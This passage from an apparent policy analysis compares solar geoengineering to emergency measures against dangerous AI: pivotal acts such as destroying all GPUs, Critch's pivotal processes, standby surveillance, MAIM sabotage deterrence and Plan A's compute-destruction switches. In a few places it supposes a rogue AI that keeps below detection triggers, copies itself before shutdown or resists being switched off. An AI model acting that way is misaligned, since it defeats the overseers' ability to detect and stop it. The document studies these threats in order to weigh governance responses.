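Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this with 144 students in Bologna. The students played in teams of two, with six teams to a group in the main part of the experiment. The instructions never mentioned the climate. In each of 15 rounds, every team received 150 points and could buy up to 15 units of "production" at 4 points each. A team that bought g units earned

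150 − 4|g| − 10|G − G*|,

where G was the group's total production and G* was the total that the team preferred. Two teams preferred a total of 2, two preferred 6, and two preferred 10. Everyone knew these numbers.

The best total for the group was 6 units. But as long as the total was below 10, a team that preferred a total of 10 could spend 4 points on another unit to avoid losing 10 points. The total averaged 9.8, and the two teams that preferred 10 bought most of the units.

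In half of the groups, teams could also buy negative units to cancel out what others had bought. A country could do something similar by releasing particles that absorb sunlight and warm the planet. The total in these groups averaged 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but it swung widely from round to round. It was zero or less in about 23% of cases and 15 or more in about 16%.

The table shows average earnings per team per round. The "Nobody acts" column follows from the formula with G and g set to zero.

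| | Nobody acts | Teams can only add | Teams can add or cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team prefers 2 | 130 | 70 | 33 |
| Team prefers 6 | 90 | 109 | 67 |
| Team prefers 10 | 50 | 115 | 23 |
| Group's share of the best possible total earnings | 75% | 82% | 34% |

Free driving left the group as a whole better off than no action at all, but the teams that preferred 2 lost almost half of what they would otherwise have had. When teams could cancel each other's purchases, every kind of team ended up worse off than if nobody had acted. Some of the loss came from teams paying to undo purchases, as theory predicted. About twice as much came from totals that were too high or too low, because teams could not predict what the others would do.

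The game left out side effects and military threats, and teams could not talk to each other. Abatayo and colleagues think communication would probably improve the results. In *The human factor limits hope of climate fixes*, a news item from the research institute EIEE, one of the researchers compares such experiments to wind tunnels, which reveal flaws in an aeroplane's design before it flies.

Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which the required majority depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose unwanted geoengineering does three times as much harm to a country that opposes it as going without does to a country that wants it. Going ahead then does more good than harm only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one, so it should need over 75% of the vote. By the same reasoning, a minority of more than 25% should be able to reduce the amount. In the Bologna game, too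 much and too little were equally bad, so a simple majority would have chosen the best total, 6.

Weitzman calls his proposal exploratory and says it rests on very strong assumptions. A free driver would also have reason to ignore the vote, so other countries would need some way to make the free driver comply.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The free-driver problem could arise with AI whenever a measure is easy for one actor to use but harms others. A state that feared AI more than its neighbours did might sabotage projects they wanted to keep. But AI emergencies would differ from climate emergencies in at least three ways.

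AI emergencies could move much faster than climate emergencies. Crutzen expected 20 years of research before deployment, and even rapid warming would leave months or years for argument. Hugging Face had to stop OpenAI's agents before it knew where they came from. Because there might be no time to vote during an AI emergency, a vote like the one Weitzman proposes would have to take place beforehand, to settle what triggers an intervention and who may carry it out.

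A rogue AI might also adapt to the plans against it. The climate is hard to predict, but choosing 2 °C as a trigger does not make warming harder to detect. An AI system that knew the trigger might deliberately stay below it, which would worsen the detection problem that Sillmann and colleagues describe. It might also copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown.

The last difference is what happens when use of the reserve stops. Crutzen expected that operators could halt aerosol injection at short notice and that the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. But Gardiner notes that greenhouse gases would continue to build up while the aerosols cooled the planet. If operators stopped after several decades, the warming that the aerosols had offset, perhaps 2–6 °C, would return quickly and could do more harm than if nobody had started. Continuing could also be dangerous. Schneider,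 Kaul and Pressel (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may not prevent strong warming from direct effects of CO2*, found in simulations that more than a century of use could end with low clouds breaking up and about 5 °C of warming.

The comparison with solar geoengineering overstates the danger of suspending an AI model, because restarting the model should cause nothing like the rapid warming that could follow a sudden halt to aerosol injection. But the comparison is too reassuring about sabotage, or about an AI system that permanently disables its rivals. A country that injected aerosols by mistake could stop within the first year and let the particles fall, whereas the damage from these measures would remain after whoever used them had stopped.

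## The pivotal act: one developer using AI to stop all others

Some writers on AI safety think that the first group to control a very powerful AI should use it to stop every other group from building a dangerous one. They call this a pivotal act. The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It remains a thought experiment, because nobody has an AI that could do it. But the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who opposes the idea, wrote in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) that he had met at least a dozen people who advocated it in earnest.

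### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, this means an event that settles the problem of dangerous AI in humanity's favour, or greatly improves the odds of doing so.

The entry compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. Dealing continues until someone turns up a red ace (a good superintelligence), a black ace (a catastrophe), or a card that stops the game. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

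The definition is strict because researchers may be tempted to claim that any useful project helps to save the world. Curing cancer does not count, since it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. A pivotal act need not destroy anything. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI makes digital copies of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each day would give them about 27 years to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their builders intend. This would remove the time pressure, though they might still fail.

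Most of the controversy is about acts that stop other people's projects. Arbital's list of candidates includes a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences, ideally only for a time and with "acceptable amounts of collateral damage", but it doesn't specify who would decide what is acceptable.

### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky put the case most starkly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In outline:

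1. Soon after one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to as well.
2. If any of them builds one without solving alignment, it will kill everyone.
3. Persuasion and voluntary restraint will not stop all of them.
4. So the leading group has to stop them while few others have such an AI.
5. It cannot do this with an AI too weak to be dangerous.
6. It is easier to make a powerful AI safe for one bounded task than to make it safe in general.
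7. So the leading group should build an AI for that task and use it.

Yudkowsky guessed that five other actors would have the capability to destroy the world within two years of the first, so it would not be enough for the first to be careful. For illustration, if each of the five had an independent 20% chance of building an AI that killed everyone, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them did. Yudkowsky also argues that building an AI too weak to be dangerous would not solve the problem, because it would not stop anyone else from destroying the world.

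He thought persuasion hopeless partly because some large AI laboratories, such as Facebook's, had leaders who openly disdained talk of AI safety. He also thought that even if every powerful actor held back, chips and algorithms would keep improving until weaker actors could build the same thing, unless all progress in both hardware and software was halted worldwide.

The claim about bounded tasks is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky compares two kinds of AI. One would want exactly what humanity wants, so people could safely leave it to run the future. The other would do a limited job and let people correct it or switch it off. He thinks the first kind is far out of reach on an initial attempt, because human values are too complicated to teach. He considers the second less hopeless but expects it to fail too, because an AI that is good at completing tasks has a reason to avoid being switched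 off. An AI's abilities also spread beyond the task it was trained for, so one that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

*AGI Ruin* is a poor source for anyone who wants to recommend a pivotal act, because although Yudkowsky argues that one is necessary, he also argues that nobody is on course to build an AI that could carry it out safely.

### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that developers use to train and run most AI models. An AI would design microscopic machines that would spread across the world and destroy every GPU they found.

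He says he does not favour this, because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. But every pivotal act he knows of is politically unthinkable, so he chose one he could disown. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would need. The example serves to test whether an alignment proposal would still work on an AI that could destroy all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding methods fail this test because they apply only to weaker systems.

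The proposal is hard to judge as a policy because its proponents use a stand-in for the act and will not describe the real one. The threshold for using a reserve intervention depends on how much harm it would do, and nobody can estimate that harm without knowing what the act is.

Yudkowsky argues against milder acts on the grounds that people could probably already do anything easy enough for a harmless AI. People can't stop the other developers now, because those developers are about as capable as they are and do not want to stop. An AI would help only if it could make plans that people could not, and such an AI is dangerous. People also could not fully check its plan before it acted, and they could not rehearse it, because others would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs.

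How convincing this is depends on how much delay counts as success. In the forum thread *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on Earth*, one participant asked whether anything short of solving alignment would count as pivotal. If a ten-year delay is enough, there are ways to get it without AI, such as a worldwide ban on chip factories, which would be much less destructive than the nuclear strikes in the thread's title.

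The dilemma also assumes that the leader's AI will be vastly more capable than anything else. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another forum post, argues that if progress is fairly gradual, the first human-level AI will not be able to build GPU-melting machines. It would have to use more conventional methods, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them. The rivals might then have time to recover or retaliate.

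Most reserve interventions would follow an incident, but a group would carry out the pivotal act without one, because it had the means and expected others to catch up. It would also be relying on its own judgement that its AI was safe. The unilateralist's curse implies that the first group to act may well be one that has overestimated its AI's safety.

### Critch's objection to planning one

Critch accepts that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI. But he denies that the leading company must therefore stop them by itself. Long before it had an AI capable of a pivotal act, the company would probably have earlier AIs that could do surprising things. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

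*Pivotal Act Intentions* is mostly about the harm a company would do by planning such an act for years. The plan might involve hacking competitors, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, or threatening to do so unless they shut down. The company would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would be reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its employees would also start to distrust one another. Critch later added that the company's chief executive might wonder whether an employee would slip out with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

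Employees who left the company would take knowledge of the plan with them. Competitors would fear an attack and have a strong reason to get a powerful AI first, even if that meant taking less care. This pre-emption could begin years before anyone was able to carry out a pivotal act. Employees still at the company would feel the same pressure, and would want to use its AI as soon as it was ready, before competitors could defend themselves or shut the company down.

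A state that lost its GPUs to a foreign company might treat the loss as an attack by that company's country and retaliate, or strike first if it learned of the plan in time. The company could try to keep the plan secret, but then outsiders couldn't check its reasoning, and governments would be even more alarmed if they discovered it.

These are predictions about how people would behave. Critch does not cite a company that has tried a pivotal act, and in 2022 he thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not intend to, so there was little to observe. But the predictions rely only on ordinary motives, such as fear of attack and dislike of being second.

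One commenter objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than the difficulties of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective pivotal act together. Critch replied that the commenter was still judging the act separately from the intentions that would have to come before it. The commenter is right that the two routes need to be compared, and the comparison should include the downsides of preparing to act, as Critch argued. Neither showed which route was more likely to work.

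### Many small steps by many actors

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed pivotal processes as an alternative to pivotal acts. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would become much more secure and a network of devices could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each built part of it.

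He thinks a process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier in some ways because nobody would have to fear that a single laboratory was about to do something drastic. He does not claim that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

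This is a fair objection to the finished system, which would treat unwilling countries much as a pivotal act would. It is a weaker objection to the process of building it, because if countries build the system in stages, they can find mistakes and withdraw their support before it covers everyone.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could make the detector work. An imprecise detector would shut down computers everywhere if it acted quickly, and could let a rogue AI slip past if it acted slowly. A precise detector that nobody updated would have to recognise AI systems built after it was finished. Updates would solve that problem, but a rogue AI could get in through the people and computers that produced them. One commenter, a security engineer, suggested that people should review every alarm before the system acted, and asked what it would do if the suspected AI was in China or Russia, where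 firing a missile could cause problems.

A longer reply distinguished between "safer" in the sense of causing less harm oneself and "safer" in the sense of less harm overall. In early 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration blocked Covid-19 tests, which prevented harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by leaving people untested. Similarly, a developer that waits for many partners is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a less careful developer may cause one in the meantime. The commenter expected the first human-level AIs to destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process came first.

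That expectation explains much of the disagreement. If a pivotal act would remove the danger unless the AI built for it caused extinction itself, and one ignores the act's other harms, it improves humanity's chances when that AI is less likely to cause extinction than going without a pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which makes sense if extinction is otherwise almost certain. For someone who puts the chance of extinction without a pivotal act at 10%, an AI with a 50% chance of causing extinction would make the danger five times as great.

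People also disagree about whether small improvements can add up. A policy that made a few more AI developers take safety seriously each year would not be pivotal by Arbital's definition, though several such policies together might be enough. One participant in the discussion guessed that a planned pivotal act had only a 2–5% chance of being the solution. *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a forum discussion of the term, includes the complaint that the term draws people towards heroic actions, and that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through "heroic changes".

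Critch's opponents worried that his posts would make the subject taboo. They argued that if a pivotal act turned out to be necessary, people who had examined it for years would do better than people who thought of it at the last minute. Most of the harms Critch describes come from a company preparing to act, so one compromise is for researchers to study and criticise the idea in public without recruiting anyone to carry it out.

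### Would a government's approval make it less unilateral?

In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Critch says that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware quickly and keep them in reserve in case an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely. But he thinks AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

A government would be a better holder than a company in some respects. It has legal authority over the companies and data centres in its territory, and courts and voters may be able to hold it to account. Its approval would also address one of Critch's complaints, that the company's employees would have to be willing to break the law at home.

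Government approval would not mean that anyone abroad had consented. If the US government authorised an American company to disable every GPU in China, the act would still be unilateral from China's point of view. It might even be more dangerous, because China could no longer dismiss it as the work of one reckless company. Support from allies would reduce the risk of acting on a single government's mistake, but it would not make the target any more willing to accept the act. The same problem arises when states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects by more ordinary means.

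To avoid this, the countries that might be targets would have to agree in advance to the measure and the conditions that would trigger it. Some might still object when it was used. But officials would be enforcing a rule the objecting country had accepted, and other countries would find it easier to tell enforcement from an attack.

An AI strong enough to disarm every rival project could probably do many other things, and if it obeys whatever instructions it gets, the world's safety depends on who gives them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that developers will favor obedient AIs because they are easier to build, and because people in charge tend to prefer their own values to everyone else's.

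### Surveillance and governance on standby

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers a related reserve that states would hold. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An example would be an easy way to destroy a city using materials available everywhere. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use it whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

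Bostrom argues that surviving every kind of black ball would require two capacities. The first is preventive policing so effective that a state could intercept almost anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to, since a state that could police its own citizens perfectly might still attack its neighbours.

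Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches the video and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's income.

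The case for preparing such a system in advance is that it may be too late to build one after the discovery. A state could install the equipment and pass the necessary laws while leaving the full system off. Bostrom also describes how a society might gradually reach this position as recording becomes cheaper and more convenient, until only a small step remains. Both critics and supporters have called this "turnkey totalitarianism", a phrase that also appears in the title of The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*.

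The obvious danger is that someone activates the system without an emergency. A government could use the tags to find political opponents as easily as terrorists. Bostrom's imaginary system has safeguards, including close monitoring of the officers by both people and AI, but a government that wanted to abuse the system could change those safeguards. Governments would also face constant pressure to use it for ordinary purposes. Bostrom suggests that it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, and that benefit would make it hard to reserve for emergencies.

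Mistakes would also be common. Bostrom mentions, without recommending it, the stopgap of imprisoning people in advance if unreliable signs suggest a more than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. About 99 of every 100 people imprisoned just above that threshold would be innocent.

Bostrom says that the paper leaves out almost all the arguments against these measures, and that the omission doesn't mean those arguments are weak. The paper concludes that a vulnerable world would give people a reason to strengthen surveillance and policing, but that other reasons might outweigh it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay, criticises the remedy, arguing that surveillance and totalitarianism carry enormous risks of their own. One reader replied that Bostrom would agree, and that he makes the strength of his case depend on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

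A standby surveillance system is harder to hold in reserve than a weapon against GPUs, because a government could start using it quietly and citizens might not be able to tell, whereas the whole world would notice if its GPUs burned. Arbital classes a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal act. A group that destroyed every GPU would also need surveillance, to make sure that nobody made new ones.

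### From the pivotal act to an international halt

Yudkowsky and MIRI now campaign for governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch would be a step towards the same goal.

The new position keeps most of the old argument. Its supporters still expect several groups to reach dangerous AI at about the same time, and still think one careful developer cannot protect everyone. But a halt does not require anyone to align a powerful AI first, the step Yudkowsky thought would fail. A halt is also close to the exception he allowed in 2022, a complete stop to hardware and software progress everywhere.

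A halt would also avoid much of the harm that Critch feared. Governments would negotiate it openly, so no company would need to hide a plan to attack the others. They could lift the halt later, whereas nobody could restore a few billion melted chips.

The difficulty is now political. Yudkowsky dismissed agreements in 2022 because too many people did not want to stop, and a treaty has to overcome the same opposition. His question to Critch about countries that refuse to let their computers be monitored applies to a treaty too. Barnett and Scher propose multilateral enforcement, which would need a way to deal with a country that built a secret data centre. If that meant force, a halt would still involve coercion, but many states would be enforcing a published rule, rather than one company acting on its own judgement.

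## Threatened sabotage of rival AI projects

States might use force against each other's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival close to dominating the world through AI, and that a rival who expected this would not make the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

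The idea of attacking data centres is older than MAIM. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay that presents his own views and not the institute's, David Abecassis notes that Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium in *Time* in 2023. The moratorium's members would have to be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". MAIM requires no prior agreement, because each state would act for its own security.

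### How MAIM would deter

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why a state might threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. If only one country had superintelligence, it could quickly develop unmatched weapons and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use those weapons.

The most plausible route to such a lead is what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow into an enormous gap in ability. The developer might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.

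The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. A state would start with espionage, then covertly disrupt a project, then launch open cyberattacks on it, and then strike data centres with conventional weapons. It could escalate further by threatening targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder attacks gives the rival a chance to back down and shows it what the state will not tolerate, if diplomacy has not already made that clear.

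The name refers to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have brought devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive and would very probably get through. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think AI clearly lacks the first three of these features and the shared understanding, and may lack the rest.

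Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD is the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas a state would sabotage an AI project before it succeeded, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The saboteur's forces would not need to survive a first strike, and the victim would not need to identify the saboteur. This answers some of the seven points, but the saboteur still has to detect the project, recognise the line, attack effectively and be able to bear the consequences.

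### Seeing the project and recognising the line

Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for capable states to learn a good deal about what happens inside.

But it is easier to see a data centre than to know what it is for, since the same chips can run a chatbot or an automated research programme. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could watch a project closely and still misjudge how dangerous it is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

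Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a state may need inspections to tell whether its rival has done anything that would trigger sabotage. The state could instead threaten targets unrelated to AI until its rival let inspectors in, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

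Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that rival states can see what they are doing. But weaker security would also make it easier for others to steal a dangerous model.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a trigger for sabotage is a huge fleet of AIs that develops the next generation autonomously. Critics object that companies automate research gradually, in steps too small for any one of them to look like grounds for an attack. The MIRI essay adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a cycle of AIs building better AIs might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have this cycle taking months to years.

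They also argue that an imprecise line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. But nobody has an innocent reason to shut down another country's power grid, whereas AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate research. A vague line would leave them guessing how much they could automate without provoking sabotage.

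The MIRI essay proposes lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on advanced chip production or on the number of chips in a data centre. Under these limits, countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. MAIM would also become less of an emergency measure, because the trigger would come long before any project was close to superintelligence.

### Would sabotage be enough?

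Barnett and Scher list several precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, which still produced nuclear weapons. According to the MIRI essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

Sabotaging AI could be just as hard. If an attacker corrupts a model during training, its developers can go back to an earlier copy. Destroying hardware would mean reaching many sites with different equipment and operators. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises about an AI race, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides. He had not seen sabotage stop AI development in any game, though he admits that the sample is small.

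Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney writes that China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the models for military purposes.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a more basic objection. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so a state that expects sabotage may have little reason to stop.

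A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a state gains G if its project survives. If sabotage succeeds, the state loses the project and suffers a further loss K. If it never tries, it gains and loses nothing. When the project has a probability q of surviving, trying is worthwhile on average if

qG > (1 − q)K.

Suppose a rival gains G if its AI project survives sabotage and suffers an additional loss K if it doesn't. If K is zero, any chance of survival makes the project worth attempting. If the chance is 10%, K must be more than a ninth of G to deter the rival, and if the chance is 50%, K must be more than G. Since G may be dominance over the whole world, deterrence requires either sabotage that almost always works or a very large additional loss.

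The MIRI essay distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a state that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to harm it even if it succeeds. If sabotage can only delay a project, states would probably have to threaten punishment as well, which is more likely to lead to war. The essay acknowledges that governments are often cautious and might refuse a gamble even when the calculation favours it.

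Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even if it failed to deter. Threats against especially risky methods could push a rival towards safer ones, and the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. They add that hardening data centres despite repeated warnings would confirm a rival's belligerent intentions. This last point is weak, because a state might harden them simply because it feared an attack.

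### Would a state take the risk?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would attack American data centres. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders believed this, they would not take a Chinese threat to attack seriously.

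They also question whether superintelligence would bring dominance, since rivals might steal the leading models or stay close behind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon thinks advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a well-prepared adversary's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker could not rehearse such an operation, and the defender could use decoys and keep its systems off networks.

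But Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, warns that a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. He also notes that it is hard to threaten retaliation against an attacker nobody can identify. This makes covert sabotage easier to get away with, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defence against the aggression of a bid for dominance. Sabotage in self-defence could still be unilateral, and it would be subject to the unilateralist's curse, since the most alarmed state could act first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

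Delaney's later review of the debate breaks the prediction down into three claims and gives his own probability for each:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
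| All three | 25% |

These figures are judgements, and Delaney treats the claims as largely independent. They imply about a 17% chance of the most dangerous combination, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. The second claim also counts only delays that attacks cause, so it leaves out the outcome MAIM is meant to produce, in which the threat alone makes the United States slow down before China attacks.

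### The pressure to strike early

A state that fears sabotage of its AI project can hide its data centres, harden them, or advance the project quickly enough that an attack would no longer help. Its rival may then decide to attack while sabotage would still work.

In an invented example, a state thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's project is a bid for dominance. If the bid succeeded, the state would lose 20 units. If the state attacked, it would have an 80% chance of stopping the project but would lose 4 units through retaliation and other damage. In a year the state will know what the project is for, but by then the rival may have moved it to a bunker, where an attack would have only a 20% chance of success.

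| Choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Never attack | 6.0 |
| Attack now | 5.2 |
| Wait a year, if the project stays vulnerable | 2.4 |
| Wait a year, if the rival hardens it | 6.0 |

The state should wait if the rival's project will stay vulnerable, but attack immediately if the rival is about to harden it, even though there is a 70% chance of a false alarm. Building a bunker to prevent an attack could therefore provoke one.

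Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to leave their AI projects vulnerable. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favours deterrence, points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states would lose the milder steps on the escalation ladder and could threaten the projects only with missiles.

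Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation against any attack. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on red lines and escalation.

RAND researchers have since developed another alternative, which is to make the systems that AI development depends on more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this as a way to discourage conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

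There is Cold War precedent for both resilience and vulnerability. The superpowers left their cities exposed, but they also put missiles in submarines so that neither could win by striking first. Hardening a data centre is like hiding a missile in a submarine if the main danger is an attack on the data centre, but more like building a missile shield for cities if the main danger is what the AI will do once it is finished. Resilience also does nothing to stop a project that its developers might lose control of.

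Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states may misjudge each other. A faster and more open race could shorten that period. If Kreps is right, MAIM would have the side effect of prolonging it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous too, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

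Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early attacks, but they blame the race for this, not MAIM. They argue that states would have the same fears if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that the talks, clearer lines and eventual inspections it would add should make attacks less likely. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. But a state can adopt MAIM's threats without the cooperation from its rival that inspections require.

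### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI 2040's *Plan A* would secure that cooperation first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as a scenario that illustrates the policies it recommends. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before AI systems would otherwise have fully automated AI research. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". (Compute means computing power, and here the chips that supply it.)

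Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. The chips would go into secure data centres that both countries could audit.

If the deal broke down, the computing hardware built since it began would be destroyed. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, each country could do this through switches it controlled in the other's data centres, through the choice of where to build those data centres, or both.

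Plan A needs the threat of sabotage because a long pause would make a later race more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the chips and research that would accumulate to dry tinder. By the 2030s, many more companies and countries would have the means to develop AI dangerously fast. If the deal then failed, they could move much faster than in 2029.

How much harm a failed deal could do depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Forethought notes that if extinction was already 99% likely, a faster race could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have kept progress slow, a failed deal could make things much worse.

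Destroying the new chips would remove only part of the risk, because researchers would have published their algorithms during the deal, including ones the consortium running it considered too dangerous to use. A country that broke away could start using the banned algorithms almost immediately on whatever chips it had left.

### What consent changes

Prior consent would make each of MAIM's conditions easier to meet. Auditors could detect activity that spies might miss. The countries could write the trigger into the deal and test the switches before anyone needed them. Retaliation would be less likely, since each government would have accepted in advance that it could lose the chips covered by the deal. It would keep the chips it owned before the deal, so it would lose less than it might in an open-ended campaign of sabotage.

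Consent would also reduce the pressure to strike early, because a state that could rely on a switch next year would have less reason to bomb a data centre now. In the earlier example, the switch would keep the project vulnerable while the state waited, whereas without it the rival could use that time to build a bunker.

But mutually assured compute destruction would require each side to be sure that its switches would work even after the other had used its own. Otherwise, the first to act could destroy its rival's new chips, keep its own, and win the race that the deal was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not need this ability to retaliate after a first strike, because it relies on pre-emption.

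A false alarm could also be very expensive. By the late 2030s, much of the economy might run on the new chips, and a mistaken or hacked command could destroy them. A government might threaten to use its switches in a dispute about trade or territory. The deal would need rules on who must approve using the switches, how much evidence they must have, and how to keep the switches out of unrelated disputes.

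Consent could also lapse. A government elected in 2033 might resent a promise its predecessor made in 2029 and start removing switches or building data centres in secret. Companies and other countries that used the chips might never have agreed to let the chips be destroyed.

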